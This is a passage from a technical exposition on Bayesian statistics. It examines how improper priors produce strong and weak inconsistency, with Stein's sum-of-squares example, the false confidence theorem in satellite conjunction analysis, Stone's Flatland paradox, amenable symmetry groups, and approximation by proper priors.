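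The interval from 0 to 0.1 does not depend on the data, so for a fixed θ its coverage is either zero or one. To compare the 91% posterior probability with a single sampling probability, we can treat λ as the only parameter and θ as a random draw. Suppose the strengths of the sources follow the gamma(1.05,1) distribution. Then about 8% of the sources have strengths below 0.1, whatever the value of λ, but the statistician gives every source a 91% probability of having a strength below 0.1. In this form the example is strongly inconsistent, with a gap of about 83 percentage points.

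The factor 1/θ comes from the width of the range of sensitivities λ that fit the count. If the count is 100 and θ is 1, that range runs from roughly 80 to 120. If θ is 0.1, it runs from roughly 800 to 1,200. The second range is ten times as wide, so the flat prior gives it ten times the weight, which favors the weaker source by a factor of ten.

With a proper prior on λ, this could happen for some counts but not for all of them. For each θ, the probabilities of the counts, averaged over λ, add up to one. If a weak source makes some counts more probable than a strong source does, it has to make others less probable, and those counts would be evidence for a strong source. Under the flat prior, every count has weight 1/θ, so every count favours a weak source over a strong one. This is possible because the weights add up to infinity for every θ.

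It is also unclear what prior for θ the statistician began with. Let μ = λθ be the expected count on the second counter. Since dμ = θ dλ for fixed θ,

θ exp(−θ) dθ dλ = exp(−θ) dθ dμ.

The left-hand side combines a gamma(2,1) prior for θ with a flat prior for λ, and the right-hand side combines a gamma(1,1) prior for θ with a flat prior for μ. They are the same improper prior on the pair. It gives every range of strengths infinite weight, so the weights alone don't determine how probable one range is relative to another. The formal posterior agrees with the gamma(1,1) reading. *Remarks on Improper “Ignorance” Priors* describes the same ambiguity for a flat prior on two positive numbers, when one of them is replaced by their ratio. If the statistician instead combines gamma(2,1) with a flat prior on μ, her opinion of θ stays at gamma(2,1) after any count.

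*Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?* gives a similar example in defending a 1972 analysis by Stone and Dawid. Two quantities x and y are measured with the same uncalibrated instrument, and their joint density is θφ² exp(−φ(θx + y)). The parameter of interest, θ, is the ratio of the mean of Y to the mean of X, and 1/φ is the unknown scale of the instrument. Stone and Dawid give φ a flat prior and θ a proper one. If θ instead has a prior proportional to 1/θ, which simplifies the calculation, its formal posterior is proportional to 1/(θx + y)³, and the posterior probability that θ is less than y/x is 75% for all data. But y/x exceeds θ half the time, whatever the values of θ and φ. This is strong inconsistency with both θ and φ as fixed parameters. If the prior for φ is proportional to 1/φ, the exponent is 2 instead of 3, and the posterior probability is 50%.

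### When the gap closes far out

Some priors are inconsistent for every x and θ but have no fixed gap. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié construct one by adding the flat and exponential priors together. With X normal around θ and a prior proportional to 1 + exp(θ), the statement that θ is greater than x has a sampling probability of 50% for every θ. Its posterior probability is above 50% for every x but falls toward 50% as x decreases. It is 84% at x = 5, where the exponential part dominates, 71% at x = 0, 50.4% at x = −5 and 50.003% at x = −10. The inconsistency is therefore only weak, and Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié prove that no other statement produces a fixed gap under this prior.

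Weak inconsistency can still give an interval with high posterior probability low coverage over a large part of the parameter space. The best-known case is a problem that Charles Stein published in 1959. It has 100 unknown means θ₁, …, θ₁₀₀, with a flat prior on all of them and one observation Xᵢ of each, with variance 1. For any single mean, the interval xᵢ ± 1.96 has 95% posterior probability and 95% coverage. Stein's problem concerns the sum of the squared means, δ = θ₁² + … + θ₁₀₀².

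Let S be the sum of the squared observations. The noise has variance 1, so on average Xᵢ² exceeds θᵢ² by 1 and S exceeds δ by 100. A sensible estimate of δ is therefore S − 100. But the posterior for θᵢ is normal with mean xᵢ and variance 1, so the posterior mean of θᵢ² is xᵢ² + 1. The posterior mean of δ is then S + 100, which adds the noise variance a second time instead of subtracting it.

Suppose the true sum is 100. S is typically 200, give or take about 24. When S is 200, the posterior for δ has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of about 32, and the lower bound with 95% posterior probability is about 250. The bound covers the true sum only if S is under 28, seven standard deviations below its mean, so the coverage is practically zero. A frequentist 95% lower bound computed from the same S is about 64.

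With one mean, an error of 2 in θ² would be small compared with the uncertainty, but with n means the error is 2n, while the standard deviations grow only in proportion to √n. The excess comes from the prior, which looks neutral about each mean separately but strongly favors large sums of squares. In 100 dimensions the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r¹⁰⁰, so the flat prior gives sums of squares between 100 and 400 more than 10³⁰ times the weight of all those below 100.

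The coverage recovers when the true sum is large:

| True sum δ | Size of each mean, if all are equal | Coverage of the 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 32 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 94% |

The error stays at 200 while the standard deviation grows to about 2√δ, so the error is one standard deviation at δ = 10,000 and a tenth of one at δ = 1,000,000.

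A geometrical argument proves that the inconsistency occurs for all data and all parameter values. The observations form a point x in 100-dimensional space, and the plane through x at right angles to the line from the origin divides that space in two. The posterior for θ is centred on x, so it puts probability one half on each side of the plane. The points no further from the origin than x form a ball that touches the plane at x and otherwise lies on the origin's side. The ball's posterior probability is therefore less than one half, and the statement "δ is greater than S" has posterior probability above 50% for every x. The same argument with x and θ exchanged shows that the statement's sampling probability is below 50% for every θ. For very large sums, the ball fills almost the whole half-space near x, and both probabilities approach 50%.

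No other statement about the means gives a fixed gap between posterior probability and coverage. If we cut off the flat prior at a very large radius, only a negligible share of it lies near the edge, and elsewhere the posterior barely changes. Under the truncated prior, average posterior probability equals average coverage, so the gap cannot be the same everywhere.

The implications of low coverage for a single computed interval are less clear. Plante (1984), in *A reexamination of Stein's antifiducial example*, showed that when there are enough means, two regular procedures can produce the same set even though one has coverage below any chosen ε and the other has coverage above 1 − ε. A procedure's coverage therefore doesn't determine how much confidence to place in a particular set. In Stein's problem, though, the bound of 250 is also open to the objection that its prior gives enormous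 weight to large sums, which few people would endorse if they saw it written out.

A weak inconsistency can exist even when an interval's coverage equals its posterior probability. *Remarks on Improper “Ignorance” Priors* describes a case from Buehler and Feddersen (1963) with two observations from a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation σ are both unknown. The prior is proportional to 1/σ, a common default. The interval between the two observations contains μ with posterior probability 50% for every pair, and its coverage is also 50%. But among pairs whose sum is at most 1.5 times their difference, both taken in absolute value, the coverage is above 51.8% for every μ and σ, while the posterior probability is still 50% for each pair.

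Here the interval encloses μ more often than its posterior probability implies. The case fits the definition of weak inconsistency if we replace the statement A with a bounded payoff, as Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié also allow. The payoff is +½ when such a pair fails to enclose μ, −½ when it encloses μ, and zero for all other pairs. Its posterior expectation is zero for all data, and its sampling expectation is negative for all parameter values. No fixed gap separates the two expectations, because such pairs become very rare when μ is many standard deviations from zero.

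### The false confidence theorem

A proper prior does not make Stein's interval any better when the true sum is 100. If each mean has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1,000, the posterior hardly changes, the lower bound is still about 250, and the coverage at δ = 100 is still practically zero. This is compatible with the averaging identity only because, under the prior, the expected sum is about 100 million and the probability of a sum of 100 or less is below 10⁻²⁷⁰. The identity therefore offers little reassurance to someone who has adopted such a prior for convenience and doesn't believe it.

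Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, study this problem for satellite collisions. When two satellites are about to pass close together, operators estimate the offset between them from tracking data and compute a probability of collision. In the simplest version, the offset has two coordinates, each estimated with a normal error of standard deviation S, and the satellites collide if the distance between them is less than their combined radius R. As in Stein's problem, the quantity of interest is the length of a vector, but here the vector has only two dimensions.

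The computed probability of collision is highest when the estimated distance is zero, and it is then

1 − exp(−R²/(2S²)).

If the tracking error is ten times the satellites' combined radius, the computed probability of collision is at most 0.5%. The operator is therefore at least 99.5% confident that the satellites will miss each other, regardless of the tracking data and even if the satellites are about to collide. Balch and colleagues say that ratios of error to radius above ten are normal. Worse tracking lowers the maximum probability further, so poor data seem to make satellites safer. Engineers call this probability dilution.

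Operators can compensate by acting on very small probabilities. A NASA group that Balch and colleagues discuss treats an encounter as high risk when the computed probability exceeds 0.00044. This rule would detect 91% of head-on collisions when S/R = 10 and 65% when S/R = 20. When S/R is above 33.74, it would detect none, because even the maximum probability is below the threshold. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, the tracking error has to be under about 170 metres for the rule to detect any collision.

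Whether the 99.5% probability of no collision is a mistake depends on which encounters we count. Suppose the true offsets in many encounters are spread evenly over an area much wider than the tracking error. Of those with an estimated distance of zero and S/R = 10, about 0.5% will end in a collision, so the posterior probability is right for this group. For the encounters that do end in a collision, it is always misleading. An operator who wants to catch 95% of collisions has to consider this second group, and could move the satellite whenever the 95% confidence region for the offset includes a collision. If S/R = 100, this region has a radius of about 245R, and the rule would require roughly 60,000 manoeuvres for each real collision if the offsets are spread evenly. Balch and colleagues recommend a rule of this type because it caps the risk of failing to detect a collision. An operator may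 also need the posterior probability, which a Bayesian could use to judge whether a manoeuvre is worthwhile.

Balch and colleagues trace false confidence to the additivity of probability. Any belief that an analyst does not assign to a collision goes automatically to the absence of one. Their theorem says that this produces false confidence in almost every continuous problem. Suppose that for each x the posterior for θ has a bounded density. Then for any true value θ, any α and any p between zero and one, there is a set A that does not contain θ but satisfies

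P(the posterior probability of A is at least 1 − α | θ) ≥ p.

The proof is short:

1. The height of the posterior density varies with the data, but some number η is large enough that the density stays below η with sampling probability at least p.
2. Choose a neighbourhood B of the true θ with volume α/η. When the density stays below η, the posterior probability of B is at most η × α/η = α.
3. Let A be everything outside B. It excludes the true θ, and because probabilities add up to one, its posterior probability is at least 1 − α.

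If X is normal with mean θ and variance 1, and the prior on θ is flat, the posterior density never exceeds 0.399. An interval of length 0.1 centred on the true θ therefore has a posterior probability below 4%, so the false statement that θ lies outside it has a posterior probability above 96% for every x. A larger sample would raise the peak of the posterior density, so the interval would have to be shorter to keep the probability of the false statement this high. The theorem applies at any sample size and to both proper and improper priors.

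The theorem therefore differs from strong inconsistency, which a proper prior excludes. In the theorem, the set A depends on the true θ, which nobody knows, whereas strong inconsistency concerns a single statement about the data and the parameter that the statistician can write down without knowing θ. Once we fix A, it is false only for parameter values inside the small set B, so a proper prior usually gives it a high probability before any data arrive. For a normal prior with variance 1, the region outside an interval of length 0.1 has prior probability of at least 96%. The data need not raise the probability of A, and conglomerability holds throughout.

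### Replies to the theorem

The easiest reply is that the theorem is trivial, and *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) concedes that in one sense it is. With a continuous posterior, the hypothesis that the parameter takes any value except the true one is false, yet it has posterior probability one. The claim that the parameter lies outside a small neighbourhood of the true value is also very weak, and it would be odd for an analyst who doesn't know the true value to doubt it. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) explains that a false hypothesis is made up of many small false parts, none of which the data fully refute, and that their small probabilities can add up to a large one.

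The theorem proves only that affected hypotheses exist, not that they matter in practice. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found that the more extreme examples involve non-linear functions of several parameters that are not one-to-one, such as the sum of squared means or the distance between satellites. Different parameter values can then give the same result. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, also accepts that an existence result is not enough, and tries to identify the affected hypotheses. Balch and colleagues conclude that on this question "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong", but their argument rests mostly on the satellite example, because the theorem would hold even if the affected hypotheses were of no interest to anyone.

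*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) attributes false confidence to a wrong prior. If nature draws θ from the statistician's prior, posterior probabilities are correct on average. The false confidence theorem instead holds θ fixed, which amounts to a true prior concentrated on a single point. Any prior that is more spread out is then wrong, and nobody can choose the right one without already knowing θ. A Bayesian with a defensible prior can reply that posterior probabilities only need to be accurate on average over that prior. This reply is weaker when the statistician adopted a flat prior by default, and if the prior is improper, nobody can draw θ from it at all.

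In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) accept the satellite example but reject the explanation given for it. They blame the way the Bayesian calculation turns a flat prior on the two coordinates into a distribution for the distance δ. They propose using a confidence distribution, which looks like a posterior but whose intervals have correct coverage by construction. To find the confidence that the distance is at most d, they compute the probability of an estimate larger than the one observed, assuming the true distance is d.

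In one of their examples the combined radius is 2, the true distance is 1.99, the tracking error is 2.5 and the estimated distance is 5. The satellites are therefore going to collide, but only just. The two methods give:

| | Bayesian posterior | Confidence distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 5.61 | 4.29 |
| 90% interval | 2.01 to 9.57 | 0 to 8.63 |
| Probability of, or confidence in, a collision | just under 5% | 22% |

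Cunen and colleagues also simulated 100,000 data sets at each of several levels of tracking error. As the error grew, the Bayesian method assigned a higher and higher probability to the satellites missing each other. The confidence distribution assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only about 5% of the data sets.

Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, point out that a confidence distribution is also additive, so the theorem applies to it. It gives reliable answers about whether the distance is above or below a given value, but not about every other set. In their simulations, where the true distance is 2, the confidence distribution tends to give high confidence to the false hypothesis that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. They also accept that a satellite operator cares only about whether the distance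 is below a given value, which the confidence distribution can assess reliably. The objection is therefore correct about confidence distributions in general, but it does not refute the proposed treatment of collisions.

Their own remedy uses degrees of belief that are not additive. It starts from a plausibility for each parameter value, which is one at the centre of the confidence distribution and falls towards zero on either side. The degree of belief in a hypothesis is one minus the highest plausibility of any value outside it. In the normal example with variance 1, the plausibility of a value θ is the two-sided p-value, 2(1 − Φ(|θ − x|)). The false hypothesis that θ lies outside the interval of length 0.1 around its true value had a posterior probability above 96% for every x. The new degree of belief in this hypothesis reaches 95% only if x is at least 2.01 away from the true θ, which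 happens for 4.4% of data sets.

The drawback is that belief in a hypothesis and belief in its negation no longer add up to one. If x lies half a unit from the true θ, belief in the false hypothesis is 35% and belief in its negation is zero. The remaining 65% is uncommitted, so the analyst needs a further rule before acting on these numbers. Martin (2023), in *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral—statistical reliability balance in scientific inference*, replies that additive beliefs have a drawback too, since a statistician with false confidence risks losing money in the long run to someone who bets against the method's reliability.

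## Stone's Flatland problem and the role of symmetry

Every example of strong inconsistency so far has used a prior on a continuous quantity, where a change of scale can turn a flat prior into a steep one. In 1976 Stone published an example with a discrete parameter, known as the Flatland paradox. A uniform prior looks like the obvious choice there, and we can find every probability by counting.

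### One more toss

*On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments* (Druilhet, 2017) presents the problem with a fair four-sided die whose faces are a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹. Someone tosses it an unknown number of times and writes the results in a row. Whenever a result is the inverse of the last symbol not yet crossed out, she crosses out both. For example, the tosses a, b, b⁻¹, a leave a, a. The remaining symbols form the hidden path, θ. She then tosses the die once more, applies the same rule and shows the resulting path, x, to a statistician, who has to infer θ.

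We can picture a and b as steps east and north, and their inverses as steps west and south. The path is a thread that a walker lays out behind her and winds in whenever she retraces a step. If she walks round a block by taking the steps a, b, a⁻¹, b⁻¹, she returns to her starting point, but the thread still runs round the block, so the path has length four rather than zero.

If θ is the path a, b, the last toss cancels a step only when the die shows b⁻¹, which has probability 1/4. The probability is also 1/4 for every other hidden path except the empty one, where it is 0 because there is no step to cancel. The sampling probability of a cancellation is therefore at most 1/4 for every θ.

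Now suppose the statistician sees that x is a, b. Four hidden paths could have led to it:

| Hidden path | Last toss | Did it cancel a step? |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | no |
| a, b, a | a⁻¹ | yes |
| a, b, b | b⁻¹ | yes |
| a, b, a⁻¹ | a | yes |

Each of these had a 1/4 chance of producing x. Under a uniform prior on paths, they are equally probable given x, so the posterior probability of a cancellation is 3/4. Any other nonempty x also has one shorter candidate and three longer ones. If x is empty, all four candidates are longer and a cancellation is certain.

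The set of longer candidates thus has a posterior probability of at least 3/4 for every x, but its sampling probability of containing θ is at most 1/4 for every θ. This is strong inconsistency with a gap of 50 percentage points. A statistician who removed the last symbol of x would find θ at least 75% of the time.

### Counting the paths

The first symbol of a path can be any of the four. Each later symbol can be any of three, because the inverse of the previous symbol would cancel it. This gives 4 × 3^(ℓ−1) paths of length ℓ, so there are 4 of length one, 12 of length two and 78,732 of length ten. A uniform prior on paths gives each length three times the weight of the length before it. Druilhet credits Bruce Hill (1980) with first pointing out that length matters in this problem.

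The same calculation in terms of length shows where the error comes from. Suppose x has length k ≥ 2. A hidden path of length k − 1 grows with probability 3/4, and one of length k + 1 shrinks with probability 1/4, so the observation favours growth by 3 to 1. But the prior favours length k + 1 over length k − 1 by 9 to 1, so the posterior odds are 3 to 1 that the path shrank. The number of paths of length ℓ grows as 3^ℓ, or about exp(1.1ℓ), so the uniform prior on paths amounts to the exponential prior of the previous section, applied to length.

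We can make the prior proper by allowing only paths of up to L symbols. For L = 5 there are 485 hidden paths. Combined with the four possible last tosses, they give 1,940 equally likely cases:

| Length of x | Cases | Cases with a cancellation | Posterior probability of a cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 972 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 324 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 to 4 | 640 | 480 | 75% |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| All | 1,940 | 484 | 24.9% |

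An observed path of length 5 or 6 rules out a cancellation, because the hidden path would have had to be 6 or 7 symbols long. These observations bring the average down to 24.9%. The average is just under 1/4 because the empty path cannot get shorter.

The proportions hardly change as L grows. Two thirds of the hidden paths have length L. The observed path has length L + 1 in half of all cases and length L in a sixth. Both lengths rule out a cancellation, so a cancellation is possible in only the remaining third of cases. Its probability there is 3/4, which makes its overall probability 1/4. In the normal example, the region near the edge became a negligible share of the range as the range grew, but here it stays at about two thirds. The untruncated prior has no longest path, so no observation ever rules out a cancellation.

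Druilhet argues that the error can survive under a proper prior. Suppose a statistician is almost sure that θ has at most 100,000 symbols, and sets L at a million to be safe. Every x she expects to see is far shorter than L, and for each one her posterior probability of a cancellation is 75%. The averaging identity still holds under her prior, but that prior gives lengths up to 100,000 a total probability below 10^−429,000, which contradicts what she believes about length.

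### The same clash among whole numbers

Fraser, Monette and Ng published a related example without a die in 1985. The parameter θ is a positive whole number, and X is equally likely to be 2θ, 2θ + 1 or half of θ rounded down (or 1 if θ is 1). If θ is 5, then X is 10, 11 or 2. For every θ, the probability that X is smaller than θ is at most 1/3.

If the statistician observes x = 5, the possible values of θ are 2, 10 and 11. Under a flat prior, each has posterior probability 1/3, so θ is larger than x with probability 2/3. The same is true for every other x.

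Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié explain the connection with Flatland by writing the numbers in binary. In binary, 5 is 101, and its possible successors are 1010 (10), 1011 (11) and 10 (2), so X is the original number with a digit either added or removed on the right. If X has k digits, the original number has k − 1 or k + 1. There are 2^(ℓ−1) numbers with ℓ binary digits, so a flat prior gives the numbers with k + 1 digits four times the total weight of those with k − 1. This turns sampling odds of 2 to 1 that a digit is added into posterior odds of 2 to 1 that one was removed.

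This is the same flat prior on the whole numbers that represented the lottery, so whether it is safe depends on the model. If X differed from θ by at most a few units, the prior would do little harm. Here X is about twice θ or half of it, and the flat prior fails as it did for an instrument with multiplicative noise. A prior roughly proportional to 1/θ, which gives about equal total weight to one-digit numbers, two-digit numbers and so on, removes the conflict. The posterior probability that θ is larger than x is then 1/3 for every x above 1.

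The example also figures in a dispute over the likelihood principle, which holds that data bear on θ only through their probability under each θ. All three candidates give x the same probability, so under this principle the data favour none of them. Yet a statistician who always guessed half of x would be right at least two thirds of the time. A Bayesian who accepts the principle can still prefer this guess, but only because of the prior.

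### Amenable groups

A reasonable symmetry argument supports the uniform prior in Flatland. Suppose we add the same fixed path to the front of both θ and x, and cancel inverse symbols where the paths join. The last toss affects only the other end, so the model's probabilities do not change. We can turn any hidden path into any other this way, and only the uniform prior gives them all equal weight.

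Such transformations form a group, meaning we can combine any two of them and undo each one. The paths, joined end to end with cancellation, form the free group on a and b. Eaton and Sudderth (1999), in *Consistency and strong inconsistency of group-invariant predictive inferences*, study models with a symmetry group that can carry any parameter value to any other. They recommend right Haar measure as the prior. This is the weighting of the group that stays the same when we combine every element with a fixed element on the right. It is the flat prior on the real line and the uniform prior on the free group.

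They prove, under regularity conditions, that the posterior from right Haar measure is never strongly inconsistent if the group is amenable. A group is amenable if it has proper distributions spread so widely that shifting them makes almost no difference. Formally, there must be a sequence of densities pₙ such that, for every fixed element h,

∫ |pₙ(gh) − pₙ(g)| ν(dg) → 0,

where ν is right Haar measure and g runs over the group. The integral can never exceed 2.

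The real line is amenable. For the uniform distribution between −n and n, a shift of 3 units gives an integral of 3/n, which is 0.03 at n = 100 and 0.003 at n = 1,000. For the uniform distribution on paths of up to L symbols, adding a fixed symbol makes about half the paths longer than L, so the integral is about 1 however large L is.

No other sequence of distributions on paths would do better. Removing the final a from every path that ends in a gives every path that doesn't end in a⁻¹. If a distribution were almost unaffected by such shifts, the probability of ending in a and the probability of ending in a⁻¹ would add up to almost one. The same is true of b and b⁻¹, so the four probabilities would add up to almost two. But a path has only one last symbol, so they can add up to at most one. The free group is therefore not amenable. This argument uses only finite additivity, so these shifts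 must change even a merely finitely additive probability. On the whole numbers, by contrast, many such probabilities stay the same when we shift every number by one.

Amenability lets proper priors pₙ approximate right Haar measure on average. Eaton and Sudderth take a statement's sampling probabilities and its posterior probabilities under right Haar measure, and average both using pₙ as the prior. They show that the two averages differ by at most a constant times the amount a shift changes pₙ. In an amenable group this amount tends to zero as n grows, so there cannot be a fixed gap between the sampling and posterior probabilities.

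The Flatland problem would disappear if the order of the steps did not matter, because θ would then be a point on a square grid and the group would be amenable. Of the 2L² + 2L + 1 grid points within L steps of the origin, 4L are exactly L steps away. That is 2% of the points at L = 100 and 0.2% at L = 1,000, compared with two thirds in Flatland.

### Symmetric priors without this protection

The exponential prior exp(aθ) is strongly inconsistent even though the real line is amenable. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it applies only to right Haar measure. Shifting the line multiplies the exponential prior by a constant, which cancels in Bayes's formula, so the posterior shifts with the data, just as it does under the flat prior.

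For any posterior that moves with the data in this way, θ − x has the same posterior distribution for every x. In the normal model, θ − X also has the same sampling distribution for every θ. These two distributions are equal under the flat prior. Under the exponential prior they differ, so they assign different probabilities to some set, by an amount that does not depend on x or θ. Eaton and Sudderth generalise the argument, showing that under their conditions every inference that respects the symmetry but differs from the one based on right Haar measure is strongly inconsistent.

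Their theorems fit two cases from the previous section. When noise multiplies a positive quantity m, right Haar measure is the prior proportional to 1/m, which gave correct coverage, unlike the flat prior on m. When the mean and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution are both unknown, right Haar measure is the prior proportional to 1/σ. The group in that problem is amenable, so the inconsistency that Buehler and Feddersen found there could only be weak.

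In Flatland the uniform prior passes the test that the exponential prior fails. For every x, the posterior probability that the last toss was a is 1/4, the same as its sampling probability, and this also holds for the other three faces. The error appears only in statements such as "the last toss cancelled a step", because the face that cancels depends on how the path ends.

Some standard statistical problems also have non-amenable symmetry groups. In *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors*, Eaton and Freedman consider n observations of p jointly normal quantities with mean zero and unknown variances and covariances. The model is symmetric under all invertible linear transformations of the quantities, and this group is not amenable when p is 2 or more. The invariant prior, which Harold Jeffreys recommended and many Bayesians adopted, gives strongly inconsistent predictions of the next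 observation.

Their formulas show how large the error can be. Suppose there are five quantities and five observations, and let S be the sum of the squared observed values of the first quantity. The formal prediction gives a 50% probability that its next value will lie between −√S and √S, but the sampling probability is 92%, whatever the variances and covariances. With p quantities and n observations, the sampling distribution has n degrees of freedom and the predictive distribution has n − p + 1, one fewer for each quantity after the first.

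Eaton and Sudderth describe how the statistician can avoid strong inconsistency. She uses only lower-triangular transformations with positive diagonal entries, which form an amenable group, and takes the group's right Haar measure as her prior. However, her predictions then depend on the order in which she lists the quantities. Swapping two of them can change her prediction for the same quantity, although the order has no scientific meaning. A different prior with the full symmetry would not solve this, since Eaton and Sudderth show that every prediction that respects the full symmetry is strongly inconsistent.

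### A flat prior on length

In Flatland, too, respecting the symmetry reduces accuracy. Druilhet traces the model to a 1959 book by Erich Lehmann, who used it to show that the best estimator that respects the symmetry can be inadmissible. An estimator that respects the symmetry has to add the same path to every x, and the best choice is a single symbol, which gives the right answer 25% of the time. Removing the last symbol gives the right answer at least 75% of the time, but this rule breaks the symmetry, because a path placed in front of x can cancel the symbol that the rule would have removed.

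Druilhet proposes giving up the symmetry and putting a flat prior on length. All paths of the same length remain equally probable, so a path of length ℓ has weight proportional to 1/3^ℓ. Suppose x has length 2. The shorter candidate then has nine times the weight of each of the three longer ones, so its posterior probability is 3/4 and each of the others has 1/12. The probability that the last toss cancelled a step is therefore 1/4, which matches the sampling probability. The same holds for every longer x.

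This prior is still improper because it gives equal weight to infinitely many lengths. Druilhet concludes that the paradox comes from the choice of prior and not from its infinite mass, although strong inconsistency still requires infinite mass.

In *the Flatland paradox*, the statistics blogger Xi'an replies that θ is not really a parameter. Once we fix the number of tosses, N, the die determines the distribution of both θ and x, so only N needs a prior. Xi'an suggests a prior proportional to 1/N and finds that it also favours the shortest candidate. Druilhet considers a prior on N an unnecessary complication. We could replace the die with a procedure that cannot draw the inverse of the previous symbol before the last toss. N would then equal the length of θ, and the uniform prior on paths would produce the same clash.

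The two approaches give almost the same prior. Suppose N has a flat prior. The weight of a path is then the expected number of times that an endless series of tosses produces it. Let r be the probability that the series ever cancels the current last symbol. Either the next toss does so, with probability 1/4, or it adds another symbol and the series later has to cancel both:

r = 1/4 + (3/4)r².

The solutions are 1/3 and 1, but r cannot be 1 because the path grows by half a symbol per toss on average, so r = 1/3. By symmetry, r is also the probability of ever moving from one path to any particular neighbour. The series therefore reaches a given path of length ℓ with probability 1/3^ℓ, and then visits it 1.5 times on average. So a flat prior on N gives the same relative weights as a flat prior on length, except for the weight of the empty path.

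Both priors give the empty path a special role. This is justified in the story, because the tosses start there, but the symmetry group has no such starting point. Druilhet concludes more broadly that no automatic procedure can choose a prior for someone with no information.

A prior on length need not be exactly flat to avoid a fixed gap. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié study a simplified model in which the length grows by one with a fixed probability above 1/2 and otherwise shrinks by one, except that a length of zero stays at zero instead of shrinking. If the prior gives each length λ times the weight of the previous one, it multiplies the odds of shrinkage by λ² for every observed length above zero. Any λ above 1 produces strong inconsistency, but λ = 1 does not.

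They also consider weights that grow more slowly, in proportion to λ^√ℓ. If λ = 3 and the sampling probability of shrinkage is 25%, the posterior probability of shrinkage is 61% at an observed length of 1, 27.1% at 100 and 25.2% at 10,000. The posterior probability exceeds 25% at every length, so the prior is weakly inconsistent, but they show that it is not strongly inconsistent.

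## What happens when the prior is replaced by proper ones

Statisticians who put a flat prior on the real line rarely believe that θ could be of any size. The usual defence, which Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009) describe in *The formal definition of reference priors*, is that the improper prior is a convenient approximation to a proper one. Parameters in practice have bounds, but these are wide and hard to specify, so statisticians drop them and expect nearly the same answer as any very wide range would give.

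The defence is ambiguous. It could mean that the improper prior's answers are close to the proper prior's for each fixed observation as the proper prior's range grows, or that they are close for the observations the statistician should expect if the proper prior is her real one. Almost every improper prior meets the first condition, including those that produce strong inconsistency.

### Fixed observations

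Suppose we cut an improper prior π down to a bounded range K and rescale it to have total mass one. The new posterior is the formal posterior with everything outside K removed and the rest scaled up. To compare the two posteriors we can use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it equals

π(outside K | x),

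the formal posterior probability of the values that we cut off. Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under one distribution of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. Taken from the truncated posterior to the formal one, it is −log π(K | x).

If the formal posterior is proper, the probability it assigns outside K shrinks to zero as K grows to cover the whole parameter space. Both measures therefore tend to zero for every fixed x, as Berger and colleagues prove.

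The prior exp(2θ) passes this test easily. With X normal around θ with variance 1, an observation of 5 gives a formal posterior centred on 7. If we truncate the prior to the range from −10 to 10, the formal posterior puts only 0.13% of its probability outside that range. But the truncated prior makes an observation of 5 very unlikely, because it gives 98% of its probability to values of θ between 8 and 10. A typical observation is near 10, where the formal posterior is centred on 12 and puts 98% of its probability outside the range. With a wider range, the same problem occurs near the new upper limit.

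### Averaging over the expected data

A stricter test averages the error over the data that the proper prior predicts. For a proper prior πₙ, these data have the distribution pₙ(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) πₙ(θ) dθ, and the expected total variation error is

ETV(πₙ, π) = ∫ d(πₙ(· | x), π(· | x)) pₙ(x) dx,

where d is the total variation distance. Replacing d with the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the expected Kullback–Leibler error, or EKL. A standard inequality due to Pinsker says that the divergence is at least 2d², so if the EKL tends to zero, the ETV does too.

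The two tests disagree about the exponential prior:

| Range of the truncated prior | ETV, flat prior | ETV, prior exp(2θ) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 5.6% | 84% |
| −100 to 100 | 0.56% | 84% |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 0.056% | 84% |

Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, works through an approximation that is smoother than truncation and that he credits to Stone. It replaces the prior exp(aθ) with a normal prior of mean an and variance n. The normal density is proportional to exp(aθ − θ²/(2n)), which approaches exp(aθ) at every θ as n grows.

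Take a = 2 and n = 10,000. The prior then has mean 20,000 and standard deviation 100, and the posterior mean is x + (20,000 − x)/10,001. At x = 0 the posterior is shifted up by 2.00, just as under the exponential prior. The shift is 1.00 at x = 10,000, zero at x = 20,000 and −0.03 at x = 20,300. The statistician expects data near 20,000, where her prior is almost flat and her posterior is centred very close to x. The formal posterior is right only for data near x = 0, about 200 standard deviations below where she expects them.

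As n grows, the same priors give two different limits. For each fixed x, the posterior approaches a normal distribution with mean x + 2. On average over the expected data, it approaches one with mean x. Wallstrom, following Stone, calls this second limit the probability limit. It is the ordinary flat-prior posterior, whose intervals have correct coverage, and it does not come from putting exp(2θ) into Bayes's formula.

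### Permissible priors

Berger and colleagues call an improper prior permissible if its formal posterior is proper for every x and its EKL tends to zero along at least one sequence of growing bounded ranges. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié extend the definition from truncated priors to any sequence of proper priors that, after rescaling, rises towards π at every θ. They also define an analogous property using the ETV.

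The flat prior is permissible for a single observation X = θ + noise, provided that very large noise values are rare enough. Berger and colleagues give an exception in which the noise exceeds t with probability 1/log t, for t above e. One observation in a hundred is then more than 10⁴³ above θ. The EKL is infinite for every interval of length one or more, because the divergence has no upper limit and a few extreme observations dominate the average. The ETV still tends to zero as the interval grows, though extremely slowly, and the flat prior's credible intervals have exactly the right coverage. So a prior can fail the permissibility test even when its posterior probabilities match its coverage.

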